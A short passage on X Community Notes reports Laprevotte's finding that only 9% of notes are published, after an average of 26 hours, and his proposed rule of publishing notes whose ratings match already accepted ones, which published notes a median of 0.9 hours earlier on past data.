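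Writing notes faster also makes rating them the bottleneck. Laprevotte reports that only 9% of notes on X are published, an average of 26 hours after the post. He proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on several measures, as those of notes X has already accepted. In a test on past data, this rule published notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. Saving that time could matter a great deal soon after a post appears, but by 26 hours the post has already had most of its views.
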